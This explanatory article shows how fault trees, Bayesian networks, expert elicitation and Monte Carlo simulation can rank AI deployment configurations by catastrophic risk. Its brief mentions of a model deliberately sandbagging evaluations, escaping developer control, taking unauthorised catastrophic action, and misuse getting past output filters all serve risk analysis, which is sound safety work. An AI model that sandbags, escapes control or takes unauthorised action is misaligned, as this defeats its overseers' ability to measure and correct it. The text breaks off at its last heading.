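# Quantitative risk models for ranking alternative AI configurations

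## What is compared when AI configurations are ranked by risk

Quantitative risk assessment estimates numerically how likely a technology is to cause serious harm and how bad the harm would be. Engineers developed it for nuclear plants and aircraft. The landmark example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The analysts split a reactor accident into smaller failures, assigned each a probability and combined these into an estimate for the whole plant (Jackson, Raman et al., *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

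Researchers are now adapting these methods to AI, and one use is choosing between designs. A company that has trained a large AI model can decide whether to let it search the web and run code, whether to put one filter or two on its answers, and whether to offer a smaller model instead. A risk model helps with that choice if it can show which configuration is least likely to lead to catastrophe.

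### Four configurations

The base model is the trained model from which a company builds one or more products. A configuration is an AI model together with its tools, access rules, safeguards and the setting where it is used. A safeguard is a measure added to a system to stop a hazard from causing harm.

Regulators already use a similar idea. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary rulebook from working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others, allows for many versions of one model with different tools or safeguards. Jackson and colleagues likewise assess the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone.

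An invented example will serve throughout. A company wants to offer laboratory scientists an assistant that plans experiments and analyses their data. It has four candidates:

- A is a base model with tools (web search and the ability to run code) and one output filter, a program that checks each answer and blocks the dangerous ones.
- B is A without the tools.
- C is A with a second output filter, which the company made from the same base model.
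- D is a separately trained, narrower model that can do the scientists' work and little else.

B, C and D may not be safer than A, although each seems to be. B cannot act on its own, but a user can copy its code and run it by hand. C has one more check, but the second filter may miss the same dangers that the base model fails to recognise. D can do less, but the field it specialises in may be the dangerous one. Common sense is also of little help in judging whether B is safer than C, or C than D.

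Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a hazard as a source of danger and write risk symbolically as risk = hazard / safeguards. The ocean, for example, is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, while crossing it in an ocean liner carries a small one. In these terms, B has a smaller hazard than A and the same safeguard, C has the same hazard as A and more safeguards, and D has a different hazard.

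### What counts as a catastrophe

Any risk ranking needs a defined harm. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), for example, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

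The legislature excluded information that the model outputs if people can already get it, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a model trained on broad data for general use). It also excluded lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The statute defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. D is narrow and perhaps small, so it may fall outside the statute. Its "catastrophic risk" would then be zero by definition, even if it helped to kill many people. An analyst who compares D with A should therefore apply the statute's threshold of harm to all four configurations, whatever the legal class of the model.

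### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its consequence $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$$

In one scenario for A, a malicious user could get a job at a laboratory and persuade the assistant to help with a dangerous step, the filter could miss the answer, and the project could succeed. The scenario's probability has to be stated for a period, usually a year. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They conclude that a model's score on a test of dangerous capability is an input to a risk model rather than an estimate of risk, because it leaves out who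 would misuse the model, against what target and by what path. So if D scores lower than A on a biology test, that alone does not put D below A in a ranking of risk.

People often shorten the definition of risk to "probability times consequence". By that measure, a 1-in-10 yearly chance of 10 deaths and a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of 100,000 deaths are equal, because both average one death a year. Kaplan and Garrick reject the shortcut for that reason and prefer a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of that much damage or more.

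Risk curves can cross. Suppose (all numbers for A to D here and below are invented) that A has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing more than 50 people and a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of killing more than a million, while D's chances are 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100,000. D is then half as likely as A to kill more than 50 people but ten times as likely to kill more than a million, and there is no fact about which has "less risk" until someone decides which deaths to count and how. Fixing a single top event, the catastrophic outcome whose probability the analyst calculates, removes the problem by keeping one point of each curve and discarding the rest. That is often reasonable, but the choice of threshold can determine the ranking before anyone has estimated any probabilities.

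### Chance and lack of knowledge

Suppose A's output filter misses 1 in 200 dangerous answers. Which ones it misses is a matter of chance, and no amount of study would remove that uncertainty. Now suppose the company does not know the miss rate. It is 90% confident that the rate is 1 in 200 but sees a 10% chance that it is 1 in 20. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. A test with 2,000 dangerous answers would produce about 10 misses if the rate is 1 in 200 and about 100 if it is 1 in 20.

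Kaplan and Garrick distinguish the two as "frequency" and "probability". Frequency is how often something would happen if the situation could be repeated many times. Probability is a degree of confidence, including confidence about what the frequency is. Combining them gives the company an overall probability of 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0095, or a little under 1%, that the filter misses the next dangerous answer. That figure is fine for a single answer. Over 10,000 dangerous answers it suggests 95 misses, but the actual number will almost certainly be about 50 or about 500. Chance variation tends to average out over many uses, whereas an error in the estimated miss rate affects every use in the same direction.

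Touzet and colleagues consider most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to be epistemic. There is little historical data, outside researchers lack access to the models, and developers have no blueprint of how the models work because an automatic procedure fits them to data. Laboratory tests only partly reduce the uncertainty, since a model may behave differently outside the laboratory.

### How large, how different, which is larger

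A ranking answers only the question of which configuration, A or B, has the larger risk. People tend to confuse that question with two others: how large A's risk is, which requires an absolute estimate, and how much larger it is than B's.

Suppose the estimated risks are 1 in 1,000 a year for configuration A and 1 in 4,000 for configuration B. If both figures are ten times too low because the analysts underestimated the number of malicious users, the difference between them is also ten times too low, but A is still four times as risky as B and the ranking is correct. If only B's figure is ten times too low, B's true risk is 1 in 400 and the ranking reverses. Whether an error in the estimates also changes the ranking therefore depends on whether it affects both configurations alike.

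The idea of trusting the comparison more than the figures is old. Kaplan and Garrick mention that analysts had introduced "relative risk" to compare designs when they had little confidence in the calculation for each design. Kaplan and Garrick found the notion awkward and preferred to state the uncertainty in full for both systems, then compare the results.

Whether a ranking is enough depends on the decision. Signatories of the Code may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risk acceptable, so they need some idea of how large the risk is; the safest of four configurations may still be too dangerous to release. If C's second filter makes the assistant slower and more expensive, the company needs to know how much risk the filter removes. The ranking alone is enough when the options cost the same and are equally useful. Kaplan and Garrick go further and hold that no risk is acceptable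 or unacceptable apart from the costs and benefits that come with it.

### What makes the comparison fair

Kaplan and Garrick also remark that a risk is unacceptable if one could get the same benefit in another way with less risk. The configurations being compared therefore have to do the same task. If B, without tools, can complete only half of the scientists' analyses, then part of its lower risk comes from doing less work, and the company could get that part of the reduction by running A half as often.

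The comparison must also assume the same amount of use. Suppose D is half as risky as A per task, but is so fast that the scientists give it five times as many tasks. If risk grows in proportion to use, D's yearly risk is two and a half times A's. The period must match too, since comparing a monthly figure for A with a yearly one for D would understate A's relative risk by a factor of about twelve. Both figures must also measure the same harm, with the same threshold. Much of this work belongs at the start of an assessment, when the analysts define the intended use, the operating conditions and the boundary of the system. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add foreseeable misuse to that list and warn that methods for anticipating it are still immature.

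The easiest condition to forget is that the comparison must include people who leave for another assistant. In the figures above, the risk is 1 in 1,000 for A and 1 in 4,000 for B. Suppose 30% of the use moves from B to another company's assistant because the scientists want tools. Suppose also that this assistant has tools and no filter, and would carry a yearly risk of 3 in 1,000 if it took all of the use. Offering B then leads to a total risk of 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.075 in 1,000, slightly more than offering A. This result depends on a guess about behaviour, because B is still the better choice if less than about 27% of the use moves.

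Whether to count risk that moves elsewhere depends partly on the purpose of the ranking. California's definition concerns what a developer's own model contributes to, so a company that only wants to know its position under the statute can ignore the other assistant. Someone who wants to know how many people will die has to include it. Kaplan and Garrick made a related point about nuclear power. Critics distrusted the reactor studies because no list of accidents is complete, but the alternatives to building reactors also needed risk analyses, which would be incomplete in the same way. Withholding the assistant altogether is also an option that carries risk.

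### Who asks for such estimates

The EU's Code of Practice supports its AI Act, and the Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show that they comply with the Act by other means, and the European Commission will begin enforcement on August 2, 2026.

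Signatories commit to two things that bear directly on risk models. For each systemic risk, a category that includes weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, they must model the pathways by which harm could come about, and they must estimate its probability and severity. They must also report to the EU's AI Office how the versions of a model differ in their safeguards and risks, and compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk of the model "fully elicited", that is, after testers have done their best to bring out everything it can do. This is already a comparison of configurations, though only of configurations that share a base model. (A separate rule lightens some duties for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.)

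However, the estimates need not be numbers. A signatory may report a probability distribution or a level such as "moderate" or "critical". If it rates both A and B "moderate", it has met the requirement for an estimate but has no ranking.

For both modelling and estimation, signatories must use methods that are at least "state of the art". The Code's glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, so Jackson and colleagues slightly overstate when they write that the Code does not define the phrase. But the glossary names no risk-modelling method that qualifies, and according to the memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, neither the Code nor the AI Act contains a procedure for deciding which ones do. California's law also leaves the choice of method to large developers, who must publish summaries of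 their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on the subject and report that the field has no consensus on the state of the art. In practice, a company that wants to put numbers on A to D will borrow methods from older industries. Fault trees and Bayesian networks combine the probabilities of separate failures. Expert elicitation supplies those probabilities, and Monte Carlo simulation carries their uncertainty through to the result.

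## Fault trees and Bayesian networks: calculating a risk figure for each configuration

There are no records of how often an assistant like A leads to a catastrophe, but some of the smaller failures that could cause one are common enough to test or familiar enough for people to judge how likely they are. A fault tree shows how these failures combine. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US nuclear regulator. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) still called the 1981 handbook the leading technical source.

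### A tree for A and B

The analyst draws the tree from the top down. The top event here is that, within one year, the assistant materially contributes to an incident that kills more than 50 people. The analyst then places the possible direct causes beneath it. This example has two: a malicious user succeeds with the assistant's help, or the assistant does something catastrophic that nobody authorised. Either is enough, so an OR gate joins them to the top event.

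Misuse leads to catastrophe only if someone makes the attempt, the output filter fails, the model's help is decisive, and outside defences such as laboratory security and the police fail. An AND gate joins these four conditions. The analyst could also break the unauthorised action into smaller events, but here it remains a single event.

| Event | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user makes an attempt (per year) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
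| The output filter fails | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The model's help is decisive | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Outside defences fail | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Catastrophic unauthorised action (per year) | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

These invented figures replace the ones in the previous section. Each figure in the misuse path is conditional on the events above it, so 0.1 is the chance of decisive help in a project that has got past the filter. The filter's 0.2 is higher than the earlier miss rate of 1 in 200 because it covers a whole project rather than a single answer. If misses are independent, a user who draws 45 dangerous answers from the model will get at least one past such a filter about a fifth of the time.

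At an AND gate the probabilities multiply. At an OR gate the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each event does *not* happen and subtracts the result from 1, which assumes that the events are independent. For A:

$$P_A = 1 - (1 - 0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1)(1 - 0.0001) \approx 0.0002$$

For B the misuse path comes to 0.00003 and the total to about 0.00004. A's risk is therefore 1 in 5,000 a year and B's is 1 in 25,000, a ratio of five. (With probabilities this small, adding the two paths gives almost the same answer.)

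### Which failures make the difference

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to produce the top event, with no failure that could be left out. This tree has two, one containing the four misuse events and the other containing only the unauthorised action. In a large tree, software finds the minimal cut sets by simplifying the logic. For example, if X and Y together are enough to produce the top event, the software removes the combination of X, Y and Z as redundant.

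Touzet and colleagues recommend using minimal cut sets to decide which failures to quantify and reduce first. A cut set with one member deserves particular attention because that failure alone is enough to cause the harm being modelled.

The two cut sets contribute equally to A's risk, 0.0001 each. Removing the tools cuts the risk from misuse by 0.00007 and from unauthorised action by 0.00009. More than half of B's advantage therefore depends on its figure for unauthorised action, which nobody has broken down or tested. Suppose that figure should be the same as A's because users run B's code by hand. B's total would rise to 0.00013, and the ratio of A's risk to B's would fall from five to about one and a half. B would still have the lower risk, but a company that was going to give up the tools for a fivefold reduction might now keep them.

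An event tree works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. It starts from one initiating event and follows what happens next, branching wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Of 1,000 malicious attempts on A, the filter would stop 800, and another 180 would get past it but receive no decisive help. Of the remaining 20, outside defences would stop 18, and 2 would end in catastrophe. An event tree is thus better at showing near misses, while a fault tree is better at collecting every cause of one outcome. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts often combine them, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree to work out how likely each safeguard is to fail.

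### Turning the tree into a network

A Bayesian network can contain the same events as the fault tree. Each event becomes a node, and an arrow runs from one node (the parent) to another (the child) if the first affects the probability of the second. Each child has a conditional probability table, which gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. An AND gate can be written as a simple table. With four parents that each either happen or do not, the table has 16 rows, and the probability of the outcome is 1 in the row where all four happen and 0 in the other 15.

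Rewriting the tree in this way changes nothing in the result. The benefit comes when events depend on each other in ways that gates cannot express. C's two filters are an example. If the second also fails with probability 0.2, and independently of the first, both fail with probability 0.04. But suppose the company trained both filters on examples that the base model had labelled. A kind of danger that the base model does not recognise, a blind spot, would then probably get past both. The network represents this with a common parent, a "blind spot" node with arrows to both filters. Each filter has this table:

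| Blind spot in the base model | Filter holds | Filter fails |
|---|---|---|
| Present (probability 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Absent (probability 0.8) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each filter still fails with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2, exactly as in the tree. However, the probability that both fail is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.13, more than three times the figure for independent filters, because of what engineers call common-cause failure. If the second filter does nothing about unauthorised actions, C's total risk is 0.000165 rather than 0.00012, and the filter removes less than half as much risk as calculated by simple multiplication.

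### Updating on a test

Suppose the company hires a team to attack the first filter as a malicious user would, and the team gets through. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a blind spot rises from 0.2 to

$$P(\text{blind spot} \mid \text{filter failed}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2} = 0.8$$

The second filter's probability of failing then rises from 0.2 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65, although nobody has tested it. If the first filter had held, the probability of a blind spot would have dropped to 0.05, and the second filter's failure probability would have dropped to about 0.09. A spreadsheet that listed the two filters as separate figures would not have shown either change.

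### Noisy-OR gates and the leak

In an ordinary OR gate, each cause is certain to produce the effect. In a noisy-OR gate, each cause produces it only with some probability. A's help could be decisive through what the model explains or through what it does with its tools. Say the explanation is enough with probability 0.03 and the tools are enough with probability 0.072. The probability of decisive help from A is then 1 − 0.97 × 0.928, or about 0.1. Taking away the tools leaves 0.03, which is B's figure. The general formula is

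$$P(Y) = 1 - (1 - p_0)\prod_{j}(1 - p_j)^{x_j}$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that cause $j$ alone produces the effect, and $x_j$ is 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent.

The remaining term, $p_0$, is the leak, the probability that the effect occurs through a cause the analyst left out. Analysts can't measure it directly because they haven't identified the causes it covers, but omitting it amounts to estimating it as zero. A leak of 0.0001 a year at the top event, the same for both configurations, would raise A's risk figure to about 0.0003 and B's to about 0.00014.

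### One network for all the configurations

The company could build a separate network for each configuration, but the copies would soon differ in ways unrelated to the configurations. It is safer to build one network with a choice node, which has one state for each of A to D and no probabilities, because the company decides its state. Arrows run from this node to whatever the choice changes: whether the assistant has tools, how many filters there are, and how likely an unauthorised action is. The analyst sets the node to A, reads off the probability of the top event, and repeats this for B, C and D. A network with nodes for decisions and for the value of outcomes is called an influence diagram. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues list influence diagrams among the candidate structures for AI risk models and find no consensus on which structure suits which risk.

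In a single network, new evidence updates every configuration it concerns. After the failed test above, the first filter's probability of failing is 0.65 in both A and B. A's total rises to about 0.0004 and B's to about 0.0001, so both are more dangerous than the company thought, and the ratio between them has fallen from five to four. D does not share the others' base model, so it needs its own blind-spot node with different figures.

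### A six-step method for estimating risk

A group at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, has published a full procedure of this kind. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed it on cyberattacks in which the attackers use large language models. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of these gave 560 combinations, which the authors cut down by dropping the implausible ones (amateurs rarely attack well-guarded military targets) and favouring those that resemble past attacks or that AI is likely to change.
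2. Build a model of each scenario from four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The probability of success breaks down further into the steps of the attack.
3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the risk without AI, from past incidents and statistics.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. These are mostly benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and work for any model.
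5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates in a Bayesian network and run a Monte Carlo simulation to see the spread of the result.

In the second step, the authors keep splitting until an expert can estimate each part, but they warn against going too far. When a step is very narrow, experts may each imagine a different way of carrying it out, and their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen. As a small check on the third step, they sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, and noticing a planted error is easier than producing a correct figure.

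The network in the sixth step has fault-tree and event-tree fragments inside it. Along a path of $k$ steps that must all succeed, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that at least one of $K$ alternative paths succeeds follows the OR rule:

$$P_{\pi} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i \qquad\qquad P_{\text{success}} = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{K}(1 - P_{\text{path},k})$$

The totals for A and B come from these formulas. The second formula holds only if the paths are independent, and Murray and colleagues add that where two paths share a step, the analyst must calculate that step once. For example, two paths might both begin with the same attempt, which has a probability of 0.05, and each then succeed half the time. Each path has a probability of 0.025, so the OR rule gives 0.049. The correct figure is 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375, because both paths fail when there is no attempt.

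The authors also give formulas for single gates. Their OR gate is the noisy-OR above with the leak set to zero. They also have a CHOICE gate, for routes that exclude each other: an attacker who smuggles data out through an insider with a USB stick cannot also risk sending it over the network. This has nothing to do with a choice node, since the attacker makes the choice. Their AND gate, as printed, is

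$$P(Y) = \prod_{j} p_j^{x_j}$$

and it should not be used as it stands. If a required step did not happen, $x_j$ is 0 and its factor becomes 1, so the step drops out of the calculation when it ought to block the outcome. With every step missing, the formula gives a probability of 1. The path formula does not have this problem.

Murray and colleagues left out the leak to keep this first version simple, although they know it matters. They also ignore the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. Suppose there are either 10 attackers who succeed 1% of the time or 30 who succeed 3% of the time, and each case is equally likely. The average number of successes is 0.5, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives 0.4. They say they probably underestimate the total where a few enormous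 losses dominate, and that their choice of scenarios leans towards kinds of attack that are already common. They also take the evaluations of AI models at face value. If testers fail to bring out what a model can do, or the model deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging"), the risk estimate for every scenario will be too low.

The method compares attackers with AI to attackers without it. It could also compare A and B if the company ran the benchmarks with and without tools, since a difference in scores would lead to different step probabilities. As it stands, it would not distinguish A from C, because the second filter changes which answers reach the user but not the model's capability. An analyst would have to add the filter as a separate step.

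### A network for setting thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose a network with a different purpose, judging when the cyber risk from an AI system has become intolerable. AI companies already publish thresholds for this, but mostly as yes-or-no statements with undefined words such as "meaningful" uplift. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their own sample threshold is also vague. Roughly, a system crosses it if its capabilities change attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, or shift the threat dramatically. Their contribution is the procedure for turning such a statement into variables with probabilities.

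They illustrate it with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Some nodes describe the attack, such as the AI's command of language, and others describe the defence, such as email filtering. The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in phishing emails from a fully automated system, the same as for emails by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. The same study found that one AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails without a false alarm. The first finding is evidence for the attack nodes and the second for the defence nodes, and neither is enough on its own to estimate the risk.

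When data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues would treat an expert's opinion as a small set of observations, larger if the expert is more confident. An estimate that a filter fails 20% of the time, given a weight of 10, counts as 2 failures in 10 trials. If 40 real trials then produce 4 failures, the estimate becomes 6 in 50, or 12%, and the opinion's influence keeps shrinking as more results come in.

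The final node might have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", each with a probability. This suits a regulator, who needs to know whether a system exceeds a risk threshold. It is less convenient for ranking, because if most of the probability falls on "high" for both A and B, the company has to compare their probabilities of "intolerable". The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues similarly distinguishes models for checking a threshold, which should be clearest near that threshold, from models for comparing safeguards, which must correctly represent the causal routes by which each safeguard reduces harm.

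Some of the analyses Jackson and colleagues describe apply to the choice between A and B. One is to set the outcome to "happened" and calculate how likely each cause is. If a catastrophe occurred, the chance that misuse caused it would be 50% with A and 75% with B, so after removing the tools, the company should work on reducing misuse. Another is to vary one input at a time and see which changes the result most.

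The design is still a proposal. The paper presents only small illustrative networks, gives no estimate of actual risk, and reports that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. With no record of intolerable outcomes to check a network against, it suggests partial tests, such as whether the network would have predicted known AI-assisted attacks from the information available beforehand.

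### The limits of networks

The workshop report names two limits of Bayesian networks. One is that the arrows may not form a loop, so a standard network cannot represent feedback. Suppose that malicious users find a way past the company's filter, the company improves the filter, and the users look for another way. Each side's success affects the other's, but the arrow between them can point in only one direction. The analyst can copy the nodes for each month and let January's failures affect February's filter, but then has many more probabilities to estimate. It is simpler to keep the network as a snapshot and rebuild it often, though workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

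The other limit is the size of the tables. A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 rows, and so does one with five parents that each have four states. No expert will give 1,024 careful answers. A noisy-OR gate reduces the ten-parent case to eleven numbers, one for each cause and one for the leak, but it assumes that the causes act separately. That may be wrong for A, whose tools could be most useful to someone who has just had the procedure explained. The estimates may also be correlated with each other, and the number of pairs to consider rises from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. Most current models assume there are no such correlations, an assumption that is rarely justified according to the workshop report.

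Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, raise the deeper objection that a modern AI model has no parts with known failure rates that engineers could combine, as they can for the generators, lines and transformers of a power grid. The model may also fail in ways that are missing from the diagram. This objection applies fully to the unauthorised action in the tree for A. It applies less to the misuse path, where three of the four events (an attempt, a failed filter and a failed defence) occur outside the model.

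Wisakanto and colleagues therefore favour broad bands over exact probabilities, such as one for each factor of ten. A's 0.0002 would fall between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and B's 0.00004 in the band below. C would share a band with A whether its two filters fail independently or together. The bands would therefore rank B as less risky than A, but they wouldn't show whether a second filter is worth having.

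## Expert estimates and Monte Carlo simulation: calculating which configuration is probably safer

The tree for A and B had a single number for each event. A company would get most of those numbers from specialists, who would be unsure of them, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. The company then needs to know how likely B is to be safer than A, given this uncertainty.

### How experts arrive at an estimate

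Murray and colleagues collect their estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). The protocol began with requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe each step in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

Suppose experts are asked what share of malicious projects would get past A's output filter. Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone. The experts then see one another's answers under codenames, and a facilitator asks about the differences, for example what could make the share as high as one of them thinks. The discussion is meant to find out whether some experts have read the question differently, and to share evidence that only some of them had, rather than to reach agreement. Each expert then gives a second private answer,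 which may be the same as the first, and the analyst combines the second answers.

In one of the guide's examples, a group of experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef in the Great Barrier Reef. All but one put it at 0.5 or lower, but the last estimate raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, compared with a true value of 0.14. This is a single case, but it shows why Murray and colleagues give their experts the median of the first answers rather than the mean, which one extreme answer can distort.

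The guide recommends 10 to 20 participants, although estimates improve little once a group has more than 6 to 12. Using a group matters more than finding the best expert, because age, publications and reputation are poor predictors of who will estimate well. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a case study in which pooled judgements were almost always better than individual ones.

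Murray and colleagues depart from the guide in one respect, by giving the experts background material, such as past incidents and base rates, before their first answers. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding it back until the discussion, because people tend to stay close to any number they have just seen. Close agreement in the first round may then only mean that everyone started from the same base rate.

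### Four questions for each number

For each uncertain quantity, the experts answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The limits come before the best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to set their limits too close to it. Asking for the limits first makes them think about how the value could be extreme. Asking for "plausible" limits discourages useless answers such as 0% and 100%. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the true value is more likely to be outside the range than inside it.

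The analyst then rescales the ranges to a common level of confidence. If $L$ is the lowest value, $U$ the highest, $B$ the best guess, $C$ the expert's confidence and $S$ the level wanted, the new limits are

$$B - (B - L)\frac{S}{C} \qquad\text{and}\qquad B + (U - B)\frac{S}{C}$$

Say an expert thinks that between 5% and 40% of malicious projects get past the filter. Their best guess is 20%, and they are 70% confident in the range. Rescaled to 90% confidence, the range is about 1% to 46%. If the expert were only 60% confident, the rescaled lower limit would be below zero, and the analyst would set it to zero. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and the analyst rescaled the answer afterwards, which is a reason not to ask everyone for a 90% range at the start.

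The fourth question, about confidence, only makes sense for some quantities. An expert can be 70% confident that a filter's failure rate lies in a certain range, because the rate is a fact about many projects. Being 70% confident in one's own probability that a particular event will happen next year has a less clear meaning, so Hemming and colleagues drop the question for single events. Murray and colleagues keep all four questions for the steps of an attack, but they are estimating the average success rate over many varied attempts, so the problem mostly doesn't arise.

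In Murray and colleagues' approach, a full risk model may require experts to estimate tens of quantities, each at about five levels of AI capability, which can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. A company comparing A with B can reduce this work by asking only once about anything the two configurations share, such as how often malicious users make an attempt. Asking once also avoids getting two different answers to the same question.

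To save more time, Murray and colleagues tried having a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks that the attackers' AI could solve, as they should, and closely followed those of one of two human groups. However, the five simulated experts share any blind spots the model has, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

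### Turning answers into distributions

To calculate with these answers, the analyst needs a probability distribution for each quantity, which is a curve showing how much weight to give each possible value. Hemming and colleagues did not design the protocol for this purpose, and they caution that nobody had yet done the testing needed to establish a standard way of fitting the curves.

For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean heavily to either side. Its density is proportional to

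$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

and the analyst chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to match the expert's best guess and range. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 8$, for instance, the mean is 20% and the 90% range runs from about 4% to 43%.

But the peak of that curve, its single most likely value, is at 12.5%. An expert who gives a best guess of 20% could be referring to the mean or the peak, and the protocol doesn't specify which. Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as the peak. If we move the peak to 20% and keep $\alpha + \beta$ at 10, the mean becomes 26%, and the risk from misuse rises by 30%. This has little effect on the comparison between A and B, because they have the same filter. The same misunderstanding about an input that only one of them has, such as the tools, could affect the comparison much more.

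For quantities that can exceed 1, such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, a Beta distribution stretched between a minimum $a$ and a maximum $b$. With the peak at $m$, its mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

If the fitted minimum is 1 attacker, the peak is 4 and the maximum is 25, the mean is 7. Choosing this distribution sets the probability of more than 25 attackers to zero, although the expert may have thought that outcome unlikely rather than impossible.

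### Why the analyst uses one expert at a time

Experts will still disagree after the discussion. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, mentions weighting experts by credibility or choosing one of them, but thinks it can be more effective to have them discuss their sources and reasoning together. IDEA includes such a discussion but doesn't require agreement, so the analyst still needs a way to combine the experts' answers.

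For each round of the calculation, Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random, with equal chances, and take every input from that expert. They do this because an expert's answers tend to be correlated. Suppose an optimist thinks that the filter fails 10% of the time and outside defences 5%, while a pessimist thinks 40% and 20%. The chance that both fail is 0.5% for the optimist and 8% for the pessimist, which averages 4.25%. If the analyst picked an expert separately for each input, the average would fall to about 3.1%, because half of the combinations would mix the two experts' estimates. Some would pair a bad filter with excellent defences, which neither expert believes is the case.

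This method amounts to averaging the experts' whole distributions. Most users of IDEA instead average the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately. That is easier to explain, but Hemming and colleagues report that it performed poorly compared with combining fitted distributions in tests on 73 earlier expert studies.

Ranking is another reason to keep to one expert at a time, with the same expert supplying the inputs for both A and B. If A's inputs come from the pessimist and B's from the optimist, B will look safer whether or not it is.

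### Monte Carlo simulation

A dozen distributions usually can't be combined by algebra, but a computer can approximate the result by random sampling. In each draw, it picks a random value for every input, with more likely values picked more often, and calculates the top event's probability from the tree or network. After 10,000 draws, it has 10,000 possible values for A's risk. When these are sorted from lowest to highest, the 500th and 9,500th mark the ends of a 90% interval.

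The spread in Murray and colleagues' results comes entirely from uncertainty about the inputs. Each Monte Carlo draw picks a set of input values and calculates the yearly risk from them, without simulating any catastrophes. In Paté-Cornell's example of a die that may or may not be balanced, this is like picking a die without throwing it. A two-level simulation would also throw each die many times, to show how much the number of catastrophes could vary by luck. Murray and colleagues left that out to keep the method simple, and it isn't needed to rank yearly risks.

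### Comparing A and B in the same draw

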